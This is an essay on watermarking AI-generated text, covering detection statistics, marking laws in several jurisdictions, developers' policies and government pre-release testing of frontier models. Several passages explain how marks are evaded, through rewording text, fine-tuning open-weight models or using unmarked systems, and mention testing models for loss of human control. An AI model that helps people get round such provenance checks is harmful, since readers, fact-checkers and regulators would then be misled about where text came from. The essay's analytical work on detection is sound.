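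Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, gives an example using the simpler method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which sorts tokens into green and red groups and favours the green ones. In a watermarked passage of 100 tokens, 72 were green, giving a *z*-score of 4.4. Chance alone would produce a score that high about five times in a million. In an unmarked passage of 91 tokens, 51 were green, giving a *z*-score of 1.15, which is not unusual.

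A watermark can be added only where the model has a choice of words. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next and the software runs a single round between two candidates. Half the time both candidates are the same word, and the winner has a 50% chance of scoring 1. The rest of the time they differ, and the winner has a 75% chance of scoring 1 because it does so unless both words scored 0. The average chance is therefore 62.5%. When only one word is correct, as in Anthropic's example of the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, the winner's chance of scoring 1 stays at 50%.

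A marked passage of 200 tokens with a choice like this at every token would therefore score about 125, compared with 100 for human text. If only 40 of the tokens involved a choice, the passage would score about 105, and nearly a quarter of human passages score at least that much. The table shows how often a detector would catch each kind of passage if it wrongly flagged about 1% of human passages.

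| Marked passage | Expected score | *z* | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, all with a choice | 125 | 3.5 | 89% |
| 50 tokens, all with a choice | 31 | 1.8 | About 25% |
| 200 tokens, 40 with a choice | 105 | 0.7 | 5% |
| 5,000 tokens, 1,000 with a choice | 2,625 | 3.5 | 89% |

The factual passage, where the model has a choice at one token in five, has to be 25 times as long to give the same evidence. Real detectors do better because they use many rounds, though each extra round adds less. They still work poorly on short texts, factual answers and most computer code. The European Commission's code of practice accepts that watermarks in ordinary text may be less reliable, and allows companies to let only verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, use the detectors for these watermarks.

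Researchers often report results at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but a university that checked 10,000 honest essays at that rate would wrongly flag about 100 of them. Puccetti notes that a company with many users may want fewer than one false alarm in a million. In the example with 200 free choices, that standard would reduce the chance of detection from 89% to about 10%. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, says that balancing false alarms against missed detections is partly a moral choice.

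Google also offers a detector that learns from examples what marked text looks like. *TextSeal* (2026) uses a simple *z* score instead, because the learned detector became much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, and a false alarm can amount to a wrongful accusation.

Provenance metadata doesn't rely on these statistics. The signed record contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's exact contents. If anyone changes a single character, the hash no longer matches, and nobody can forge the signature without the private key. The check works as well on ten words as on ten thousand. But text copied out of a chat window loses the record, so a reader can conclude very little from a missing one.

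### What partial coverage does to the evidence

Suppose a reader has 2,000 texts, half written by people and half by AI, and a detector that finds the watermark in 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. For simplicity, assume the detector can read every company's watermark and never flags unmarked AI text.

If 900 of the 1,000 AI texts (90%) are marked, the detector finds the watermark in 720 of them. It finds no watermark in the other 180 or in the 100 unmarked AI texts, a total of 280. It also finds none in 990 of the human texts. A text with no watermark found therefore has a 280 in 1,270 chance of being AI-made, or 22%.

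Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(AI | no mark) = P(no mark | AI) × P(AI) / [P(no mark | AI) × P(AI) + P(no mark | human) × P(human)]

= (0.28 × 0.5) / (0.28 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.22

The 0.28 is the share of AI texts in which the detector finds no mark. It equals 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, because 90% of AI texts are marked and the detector finds 80% of those marks. If only 40% of AI texts are marked, the share rises to 0.68 and the answer rises to 41%.

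| Share of AI texts that are marked | Chance of AI if the detector finds a mark | Chance of AI if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 22% |
| 40% | 97% | 41% |
| 10% | 89% | 48% |

Before checking for a watermark, the reader puts the chance that a text is AI-written at 50%. If 40% of AI text comes from systems that add watermarks, finding a mark raises that chance to 97%, but finding none lowers it only to 41%. A mark is still strong evidence of AI because a foreign developer's failure to mark its output can't put a watermark into a human's text. Finding no mark is much weaker evidence of human writing than it would be if every system added one, because the text could also come from an AI system that doesn't.

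Wider adoption of the rule can't solve the whole problem, because the detector misses some marks. Even if every AI system marked its text, a text with no detected mark would have a 17% chance of being AI-made. With coverage at 90%, that chance is 22%. Improving the detector so that it catches 95% of marked texts would reduce it to 13%, compared with 17% from extending the rule to every developer.

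The figures for texts with a detected mark depend on the assumption that half of all texts checked come from AI. If only 5% do, and 40% of those are marked, a text with a detected mark has only a 63% chance of being AI-made. Most of the texts a reader checks are then human-written, so even a 1% error rate produces many false alarms.

False alarms become more common when each company uses its own watermark key, because a reader who doesn't know which company's model might have written a text has to try every company's detector. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, nearly 10% of human texts will be flagged by at least one of them. If half of all texts are AI-made and 40% of those are marked, a flagged text would have a 77% chance of being AI-made, down from 97% with a single detector. Puccetti suggests a central service that would pass each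 text to the participating companies' detectors. For its results to be trustworthy, the companies would need to set their detectors' false-alarm rates well below 1%.

A genuine mark also doesn't establish who wrote a text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise other people's work. If Claude only corrects the commas, the changes may be too few for a detector to notice, but a translation is marked throughout because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release that a person drafted and Claude tidied up could carry the mark. The "chance of AI" in these calculations is best read as the chance that AI chose many of the words.

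### People who want to deceive

The calculation so far assumes that people choose between marked and unmarked systems at random. But someone who wants to pass off machine-written reviews as real customers' work has a reason to choose a system without a watermark. Watermarks therefore probably cover a smaller share of deceptive AI text than of AI text in general.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 AI texts are fake reviews, and only 20 of those are marked. Total coverage is still 90% if 880 of the other 900 texts are marked. The detector then finds 704 of those 900 but only 16 of the 100 fake reviews. Fake reviews make up 10% of all the AI texts but 30% of the ones in which the detector finds no mark.

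If a shopper thinks a review is equally likely to be genuine or one of these fakes, a missing mark lowers the chance that it is fake only from 50% to 46%. Using the 90% figure for AI text in general would wrongly lower it to 22%. For the same reason, anyone using the net-reduction formula to judge a watermark against fraud needs the share of fraudulent text that comes from covered systems, which may be far below those systems' share of the market.

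The 20% in this example is invented, and the true figure is hard to measure because successful deception is hard to find. Some deceivers are careless or don't know about watermarks and will use whichever chatbot they already have, so a watermark can catch them. It might also do some harm if the public comes to expect AI text to carry a mark and so trusts unmarked text more.

Software that detects AI text by its typical phrasing doesn't need a watermark key, so it can also check text from systems that add no watermark. But Dathathri and colleagues warn that such software performs inconsistently and may wrongly flag some groups more often, such as people writing in a second language. The differences between AI and human writing that it relies on may also shrink as models improve. The EU's code of practice makes this kind of detection optional because its drafters did not consider it mature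 enough.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone running a copy can leave out a watermark that is added as the model picks its tokens. *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains that the developer has to build the watermark into the weights, so that ordinary software produces marked text.

Puccetti calls this *structural marking* and describes two ways to do it. A developer can include watermarked text in the training data, so the model learns to write with the same pattern. In one experiment, marking as little as 5% of the training data was enough to make the model's output detectable. Alternatively, the developer can add small random numbers to some of the model's parameters and keep those numbers as the key.

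Detecting a structural mark usually requires a longer passage than detecting an ordinary watermark, and some detectors need access to the model. *MarkTune* (2025) came close to the performance of ordinary watermarks by training models to produce a stronger structural mark without making their writing worse. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) found that a structural mark mostly survived compression of the model but became much harder to detect after further training.

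Even a very durable watermark would not affect the unmarked models that people have already downloaded. These models will remain available for years, though fewer people may want them as better ones appear.

The EU's code has become less demanding about watermarks in open-weight models. Its first draft suggested that these models should carry structural marks, according to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, wanted stronger requirements for open-weight models than the second draft contained. The final version encourages but doesn't require companies that make models to build in watermarking and supply a detector before release. Developers of open-source models need only advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks.

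Legislators could reasonably ask a well-funded developer that already trains its own models to release them with a structural mark and a free detector. The mark would cover people who use the model unmodified, probably including many who don't intend to deceive anyone. Requiring it to survive everything users might do to the model would be unrealistic and could amount to a ban on open weights. Puccetti argues against restricting open models as a way to solve the problem.

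A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers controls how the model picks its tokens, so it can add an ordinary watermark, as Anthropic or Google does. A website that only distributes weights can't do that, but it could show which models have a structural mark and link to their detectors. Neither measure helps identify text from an unmarked model that someone runs on a home computer.

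### Uses that survive partial coverage

A developer that watermarks its output can still trace it when competitors don't watermark theirs. Suppose its detector catches 80% of its marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of other texts. If the detector flags 890 of 10,000 product reviews, the developer can infer that its model wrote about 1,000 of the reviews, since 80% of 1,000 is 800 and 1% of the other 9,000 is 90. The watermark usually identifies only the company. Anthropic's, for example, contains nothing that identifies the user.

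Watermarks also help clean training data when only some AI systems carry them. Google Translate presumably used an early watermark to keep machine translations out of later training data, according to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). If half of a collection of web pages is AI-made and 40% of the AI pages are marked, discarding every page where a detector finds a mark reduces the AI share from 50% to 41%, and also discards 1% of the human pages. That reduction is worthwhile for a collection of a million pages, even though a 41% chance of AI is useless as a guarantee about one essay. A developer that can use only its own detector will remove fewer AI pages.

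Honest publishers can benefit even more, because they can choose a system that adds watermarks. If a news agency produces a market report with such a system, an editor elsewhere who receives the pasted text can still check whether AI was involved, provided the passage is long enough and the editor has access to the detector. The editor will have to ask the agency how it used the AI, because the mark doesn't show whether the system wrote the report or translated it.

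When only some AI systems watermark their output, a missing watermark can't prove that a person wrote something. A university can't use it to clear a student, and a court can't use it to authenticate a letter. They need evidence of the person's own work, such as earlier drafts or a supervised exam. For photographs, a camera that signs each picture when it is taken can provide such evidence, and the signature is useful whatever AI developers in other countries do. Many honest photographers use cameras that don't sign pictures, so a missing signature is no evidence that a picture is fake.

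## How marking rules and developers' choices differ across borders

The share of AI text that carries a watermark depends on what the law requires and on what developers do for customers the law doesn't cover. In 2026 the EU's marking duty began to apply to several large developers at once, and they responded in different ways.

### Five sets of marking duties

| Where, and from when | Who has the duty | What needs a mark | Kind of mark | Penalty |
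|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, August 2, 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems | Text, images, audio and video | Hidden. Deployers add a visible label to deepfakes and some text | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, August 2, 2026 | Providers with over a million monthly users | Images, audio and video | Hidden, plus a visible one if the user wants it | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
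| China, September 1, 2025 | AI services, online platforms and users | Text, images, audio and video | Visible, plus hidden data in the file | Set by existing internet laws |
| South Korea, January 22, 2026 | Companies that offer generative AI | Generated content of all kinds | Visible or machine-readable. Deepfakes need a clear notice | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
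| India, February 20, 2026 | Online services that create or carry the content | Realistic images, audio and video | Visible, plus hidden data where feasible | Loss of legal protection for what users post |

The EU set a deadline of December 2, 2026 for generative systems already on the market to comply with its marking rules, according to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission's guidelines exempt some output, including single words, image captions, source code and messages between machines. Providers also don't have to mark text that their system has only checked for spelling and grammar.

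The hidden mark doesn't replace the visible label that deployers must provide. If a campaign group publishes an AI-written article about vaccine policy, it has to tell readers that AI wrote it, unless someone competent has reviewed the article and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A quick sign-off doesn't count as a review. Fiction and product descriptions don't need this label.

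California's AI Transparency Act is more specific about the hidden mark, which must contain the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also give the public a free tool for checking files. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment will require large online platforms to show users a file's provenance data and bar them from knowingly removing it. Requirements for camera manufacturers begin in 2028.

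China already requires platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden data and to tell viewers when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. Users can ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label, but they then become responsible for labelling it, and the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

India also places duties on platforms. An amendment to its regulations for online services requires the largest social networks to ask users whether a post is AI-generated and to take steps to verify the answer.

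Of the five jurisdictions, only the EU effectively requires a hidden mark that survives when someone copies text out of a chat window. California's and India's marking rules don't cover text. China requires a visible label on text, which a user can delete, and hidden data in the file. South Korea lets companies use a visible label instead of a hidden mark.

### Duties that add up without conflicting

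None of these laws prohibits a mark that another requires. A developer could satisfy all five with a single version of an image that has a visible label, a watermark in the pixels and signed metadata with the details that California and China require. For technical reasons, the developer would have to insert China's data before signing the file, because any later change would invalidate the signature.

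Visible labels give companies more reason to treat countries differently. In August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from AI content, though the invisible one stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). California's law allows this because it leaves the visible mark to the user, and the EU's does because it makes the deployer responsible for the visible label. A service that offered the same choice in India would probably break the rules there for realistic images. It could keep the label on only for Indian users, or keep it on for everyone and annoy customers elsewhere.

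A developer can therefore comply with all of these duties at once by following the strictest version of each, which is legal everywhere. A developer that makes separate versions of a product does so because customers dislike the strict one or because it costs more, not because the laws force it to.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic responded to the EU's marking duty by applying its marks worldwide, but OpenAI announced on October 5 that it would add text watermarks for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant, only in the EU. When the duty took effect, both companies were expected to apply their marks worldwide, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

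By December, Anthropic's list of models that support its watermark had 19 entries, including several launched before the duty began. The watermark is also present when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The main exception concerns six older models. Anthropic warns that their text may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the models choose words.

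Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI turns on its text watermark for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. Businesses anywhere that build products on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can turn it on for some models, but it is off by default.

The API probably explains much of the difference between the two companies. If a firm in Chicago builds a travel assistant on Claude, Anthropic receives requests from the firm's servers and may not be able to tell whether the traveller is in Rome or Denver. Anthropic watermarks at the model level, so the text is marked in either case. OpenAI avoids the problem by letting the firm decide.

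The AI Act gives OpenAI some basis for this, because a firm that offers its own chatbot in the EU is the provider of that system and so has the marking duty. But protecting Europeans then depends on thousands of businesses knowing about the duty and changing a setting. Some will be small firms abroad that hardly think about their European users.

OpenAI apparently found it less burdensome to separate its EU users than to mark text for everyone. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a "durable way" to limit the marks by region. If that is the whole explanation, Anthropic's customers in Ohio get the safeguard because of an engineering obstacle, and may lose it once its engineers solve the problem. The company says it is still evaluating other approaches.

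Neither company has published what a regional version would cost. They also differ in their products, customers and software, so comparing them can't establish the reason for their choices. The comparison does show that two companies selling similar products under the same law can face quite different costs for offering separate regional versions, and that one large developer found the cost acceptable within about two months of the law taking effect.

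The main risk for a developer that marks text where no law requires it is losing customers who object. Reece (2026), a blogger, called text watermarking largely misguided and hoped that OpenAI would not extend it beyond the EU. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the main criticism is that watermarking makes text less precise, when a model should choose the word that best fits the meaning. Google's test on Gemini users found no sign of this, but customers who wrongly believe that watermarks make the writing worse may still cancel their subscriptions.

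OpenAI's decision may also mean that Anthropic loses more customers by marking text worldwide. When observers expected both companies to mark text everywhere, Americans who disliked watermarks had less reason to switch, but now they can get unmarked text from ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that customers are leaving Claude for this reason, but the possibility gives Anthropic more incentive to find a way to mark text only in certain regions.

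OpenAI treats images differently from text. In May 2026, before the EU duty applied, it began adding Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API, alongside the signed metadata it already used. OpenAI announced no regional limit, and in July it extended SynthID to audio. One likely reason for treating images differently is that watermarks are more useful on images, since editing removes them much more easily from text. Another is that California, China, South Korea and India also require marks on AI images, so an unmarked version would be legal in fewer of OpenAI's markets. A marking rule may therefore spread more easily once several large jurisdictions have similar ones, because each new law makes an unmarked version less worthwhile.

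OpenAI's regional limit also leaves Europeans less protected, because marking depends on where text is generated and Europeans read text from all over the world. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 80% of the ChatGPT text an Irish reader sees was generated for users outside the EU. Even if OpenAI marked all the text it generated for users in the EU, only 20% of the ChatGPT text this reader sees would be marked. Anthropic's approach would protect the reader more because it also marks text generated outside the EU, such as in Ohio.

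OpenAI may also change its policy. It described the EU-only marking as a choice "at launch" that would give it room to learn from experience. The two companies' policies could therefore converge in either direction, and a legislator who wants marks on text from abroad can't rely on either company's current policy.

### What companies promise when they sign the Code

The AI Act requires marks that are effective, robust, reliable and interoperable as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't specify a method. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on June 10, 2026 to fill in the details. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the code has two sections, one for providers and one for deployers.

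Providers that sign the Code promise to:

- mark images, audio and video with at least two techniques, such as signed metadata and a watermark
- mark free-form text with at least one, since pasted text can't carry metadata
- prohibit users from stripping out the metadata
- offer a way to detect the marks, in principle free of charge
- make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027.

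The promise to offer a detector goes beyond the express wording of the marking duty. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must always have free access.

Deployers promise to make their labels easy to notice and, where possible, to put them in the content itself. The Commission has designed three icons for these labels. A publisher that relies on the exemption for human review must document how it reviews its articles.

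Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no watermark under the Code. Many product reviews and most social media posts are shorter than that. A fraudster can therefore generate a hundred fake 60-word reviews with a chatbot whose developer follows the Code, and none of them needs to carry a mark. This gap would remain even if every country adopted the Code.

The threshold reflects how little evidence a short passage contains. OpenAI set its detector to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts. At that setting, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Detection dropped to 17% when a quarter of the words had changed, as the title of Rijo's article indicates. Someone who rewrites a paragraph before posting it will usually escape detection,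 whatever country they live in.

### Who has signed, and what the others do

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. On November 18 the European Commission listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers, 219 had signed the section for deployers, and 56 had signed both.

These totals are a poor guide to how much AI content carries a mark. The signatories include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the provincial council of Barcelona. Companies that sell marking and detection tools can sign even the providers' section, though they may not generate any content themselves. It matters more whether the companies behind the most widely used models have signed.

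| Developer | Signed the providers' section by November 18? | What it does about text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Marks it worldwide |
| OpenAI | Yes | Marks it in the EU in ChatGPT and Codex. Optional for API customers everywhere |
| Mistral | Yes | Marks it by default in its assistant, Vibe. Optional for API customers |
| Google | Yes | Watermarked Gemini's text before the EU duty applied |
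| Meta and Microsoft | Yes | Have promised to mark it under the Code |
| Amazon, Apple and xAI | No | Must mark it in the EU by a method of their own choosing |
| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent | No | Must label it in mainland China, and mark it in any service they offer in the EU |

Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* announced the company's marks on December 2, the day the transition period for existing systems ended. Like OpenAI, the French company leaves the watermark off in its API unless the customer turns it on. Two of the three companies with well-documented policies for business customers therefore let those customers decide.

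Google is a poor example of a company changing its behaviour because of the EU. It described using text watermarks in Gemini in 2024, almost two years before the EU's marking duty applied. The AI Act was already in force by then, so Google may have been preparing for it, but it also had its own reasons, such as keeping machine-written text out of its training data.

The Code helps companies demonstrate compliance with EU law, so a company can follow it fully while leaving text in Texas unmarked. Meta and Microsoft have signed it, but their signatures aren't evidence of what they do for customers outside the EU.

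Companies that haven't signed the Code have the same legal duty if they offer generative systems in the EU. They have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate, usually by comparing them with the Code, and Paul, Weiss expects them to face closer scrutiny. Companies that haven't signed may still offer models whose output is marked. Apple hasn't signed, but *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google's detector for images and video, released globally in October, is due to work with Apple's models "soon". Amazon hasn't signed either, but it sells access to Claude, whose text is marked.

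The Chinese developers' absence matters more for their open-weight models than for their apps, because neither EU regulators nor China's labelling measures can do much about a copy of a model on a private computer.

In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that 19 (38%) had adequate machine-readable marking. That was more than a year before the EU duty applied. The survey counted each generator equally, so the share of AI images with a mark may have been higher or lower, depending on which generators people used most.

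The signatures collected since then can't be compared with that figure, because they are promises from many kinds of organisation. A better test of the law would be to check the same 50 generators again, once from Paris and once from Ohio. An increase in marking in both places would probably mean the rule had spread beyond the EU, while an increase only in Paris would mean companies were making separate versions. Researchers would still have to allow for California's law, which started on the same day as the EU's.

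### Reading one another's marks

A fact-checker in Madrid can't use a single tool to test a suspicious article for every company's watermark. Each company has its own secret key, and OpenAI also has its own method, called textGrain. As ArentFox Schiff points out, nobody without the key can independently confirm a company's result.

The companies can't solve this by publishing their keys. Anyone with a key could write a defamatory article that appeared to come from Claude, or keep rewording a real Claude text until the detector stopped finding the mark. In the study for the Commission, Puccetti found a related trade-off even when keys stay secret. Marks that survive editing are easier to abuse because they remain after someone adds malicious claims to the text, while marks that nobody can forge, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove.

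Puccetti concluded that no existing method for marking text can meet the Act's interoperability requirement unless providers agree with one another and with regulators. The obstacle is therefore largely coordination, because a company can build an excellent watermark alone but can't make a competitor's detector recognise it.

The Code suggests three ways to reach agreement. The companies could set up a standard system that passes a reader's text to each of their detectors. They could add a software-readable signpost to the content that identifies whose detector to use. Or they could adopt a shared method that doesn't depend on the provider.

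Passing each text to every detector requires the least change to the watermarks. A trusted authority could run the central service that Puccetti suggests, which would check for signed metadata before trying the detectors. If several trusted third parties provided the service instead, the companies would have to standardise less.

False alarms still add up as the number of detectors grows. With 50 independent detectors, each company would have to reduce its false-alarm rate to about 0.02% to keep the combined rate at about 1%, and its detector would then miss many more marked texts. A reliable signpost to the right detector would avoid this, because the reader's software would need to run only that one. But a signpost in text would have to survive copying and editing, the same problem that makes watermarks unreliable.

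Companies have made more progress with images. C2PA metadata follows an open standard that any compatible tool can read, and OpenAI and Google both use SynthID in their images. But at launch, OpenAI's public checking tool worked only on images from OpenAI.

Access to the text detectors is uneven too. Mistral has a public page for checking content. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case, while Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and fact-checkers. Both companies have reason to be cautious, because a false alarm could lead to an unfair accusation. But a shopper in Brazil gains little from the worldwide marking of Claude's text if she cannot check it. For now, people abroad benefit from worldwide marking mostly through the specialists who can get access.

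The companies have until February 2, 2027 to make their detectors work together, and the Code lets them choose how. The Commission planned two task forces, starting in September 2026, in which signatories would share what works. If they succeed, a fact-checker will be able to check a text against all the participating companies' marks in one step.

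## Whether testing before release works when one jurisdiction requires it

OpenAI limits its text marks to European users, but it would find it much harder to limit the benefits of a safety test to Europe. If testers in Brussels find that a model will help someone break into a hospital's computers, the developer also learns this about the model it sells in Ohio.

### Why a test can help people in other countries

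Whether people in other countries also get a repair depends on how the developer makes it. If the developer retrains the model to refuse a kind of request, keeping the old version for foreign customers means maintaining two models. Few customers need help with attacking hospitals, apart from security researchers, who test defences with the same requests an attacker would make. In the terms used earlier, *S* is high and *D* is low, so the developer will probably ship the repair to everyone. But the developer could instead put a filter in front of the model, which it can switch on country by country.

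On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Presumably it had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality.

For a test in one jurisdiction to protect people elsewhere, three conditions matter:

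- The test comes before release anywhere. Otherwise people in other countries use the untested model in the meantime.
- Someone acts on the result. The developer can repair the model or hold it back, or other governments can prepare for the danger if they see the findings.
- The developer needs the testing jurisdiction's market. If it doesn't, it can give up the market and skip the test.

A voluntary testing scheme can work without the threat of losing a market if developers have another reason to take part, such as free expert help in finding flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, works this way and has no legal power to demand access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

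### What governments require or offer

Many measures called testing rules only require a developer to describe its tests. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Scheme | Testing, disclosure or neither | Who tests | Can a bad result stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the safety chapter of its general-purpose AI code | Testing, for models with systemic risk | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it follows the code | Yes, in the EU |
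| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | The developer, which must describe any outside involvement | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Disclosure | The developer, as in California | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Neither. Developers may volunteer models for review | The National Security Agency and other federal agencies | Not under the order, but the government has restricted models by other means |
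| Agreements with the US institute, CAISI | Neither. Access is voluntary | CAISI | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Neither. Access is voluntary | The institute | No |
| China's pre-launch assessment | Testing, for public services that could influence opinion | The developer or an assessor it hires, then the authorities | Yes, for public services in mainland China |

The EU has the broadest testing duty. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. A voluntary code from 2025, separate from the one on marking, fills in the details. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and large-scale manipulation. They also agree to set limits on acceptable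 risk in advance and not to release a model that exceeds them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU.

Testing under the code continues after release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office said at a meeting in July 2026 that information about how customers use a model can supplement the earlier evaluations. This is sensible because testers can't anticipate everything that millions of users will try. The main weakness is that developers still do much of the testing of their own products.

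SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. When developers deploy such a model, they must publish a transparency report on matters such as the risks they assessed, the steps they took to reduce them and the role of any third parties. The largest developers must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks.

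A developer can meet these duties without telling the public much. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complied by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms.

New York's law is nearly the same as California's but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of the 15 days California normally allows, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York's law also allows higher fines for repeat violations, up to $3 million.

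A law that Illinois's governor signed in 2026 adds independent audits of the largest developers. The auditors will check how a developer manages its risks rather than test each model before release. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects the auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble.

No American law yet requires developers to submit models to the government for testing. Knapp (2026) writes in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that a Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would require this. A House draft, the Great American AI Act, relies on licensed auditors instead. Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the House draft would also override state laws on AI development.

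The federal government has instead asked developers to cooperate. The June 2 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to create a classified test of how well models can hack. Developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

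The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps in this arrangement. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that houses CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements didn't require anyone to publish the results, and not every leading developer had one.

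In practice the government has gone further than the order. Two weeks after the export controls on Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer, and that the scheme is therefore voluntary in name only.

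The Center is a critic of the administration, but in June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the scheme as involuntary preapproval. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Still, refusing a request would be risky for a developer that has watched a competitor lose a product.

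The GPT-5.6 review delayed the model's release to the general public by 12 days everywhere, so the public abroad was not using it while American officials examined it. For people abroad, that is the hardest condition to secure. If the review led to any fixes, foreign users probably received them too.

Foreign governments can't learn much from these reviews, however. The benchmark is classified, and the White House finished the rules for the voluntary scheme in August without publishing them, according to CBS News' September report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the rules covered and whether they prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. California's law requires less of developers, but foreigners can read more because its reports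 are public.

American policy was still changing in December. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for board reviews and for standards on controlling their models. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

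China has a compulsory assessment, but it covers different dangers. Its 2024 guidance lists 31 risks, most of them concerning political content, discrimination, unfair business practices, and personal rights. Assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the system, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The authorities then decide whether to let the service launch. A foreign government can learn from a pass that the chatbot avoids forbidden topics, but it learns very little about whether the model can hack a power grid.

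### Release elsewhere first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute, which has typically tested such models before release, did not test these beforehand. Anthropic also limited the institute's access to another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

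The administration dropped its request in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported. The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

British residents may still have had some protection, since American agencies were examining the models and any fix would probably have reached Britain. But the executive order concerns hacking, and a British test might have looked for other dangers. The institute could also examine the public versions after launch, but people would already be using them by the time it found any flaw. Britain had no rule for either company to escape, and the American government, which had power over the developers, wanted to test the models first.

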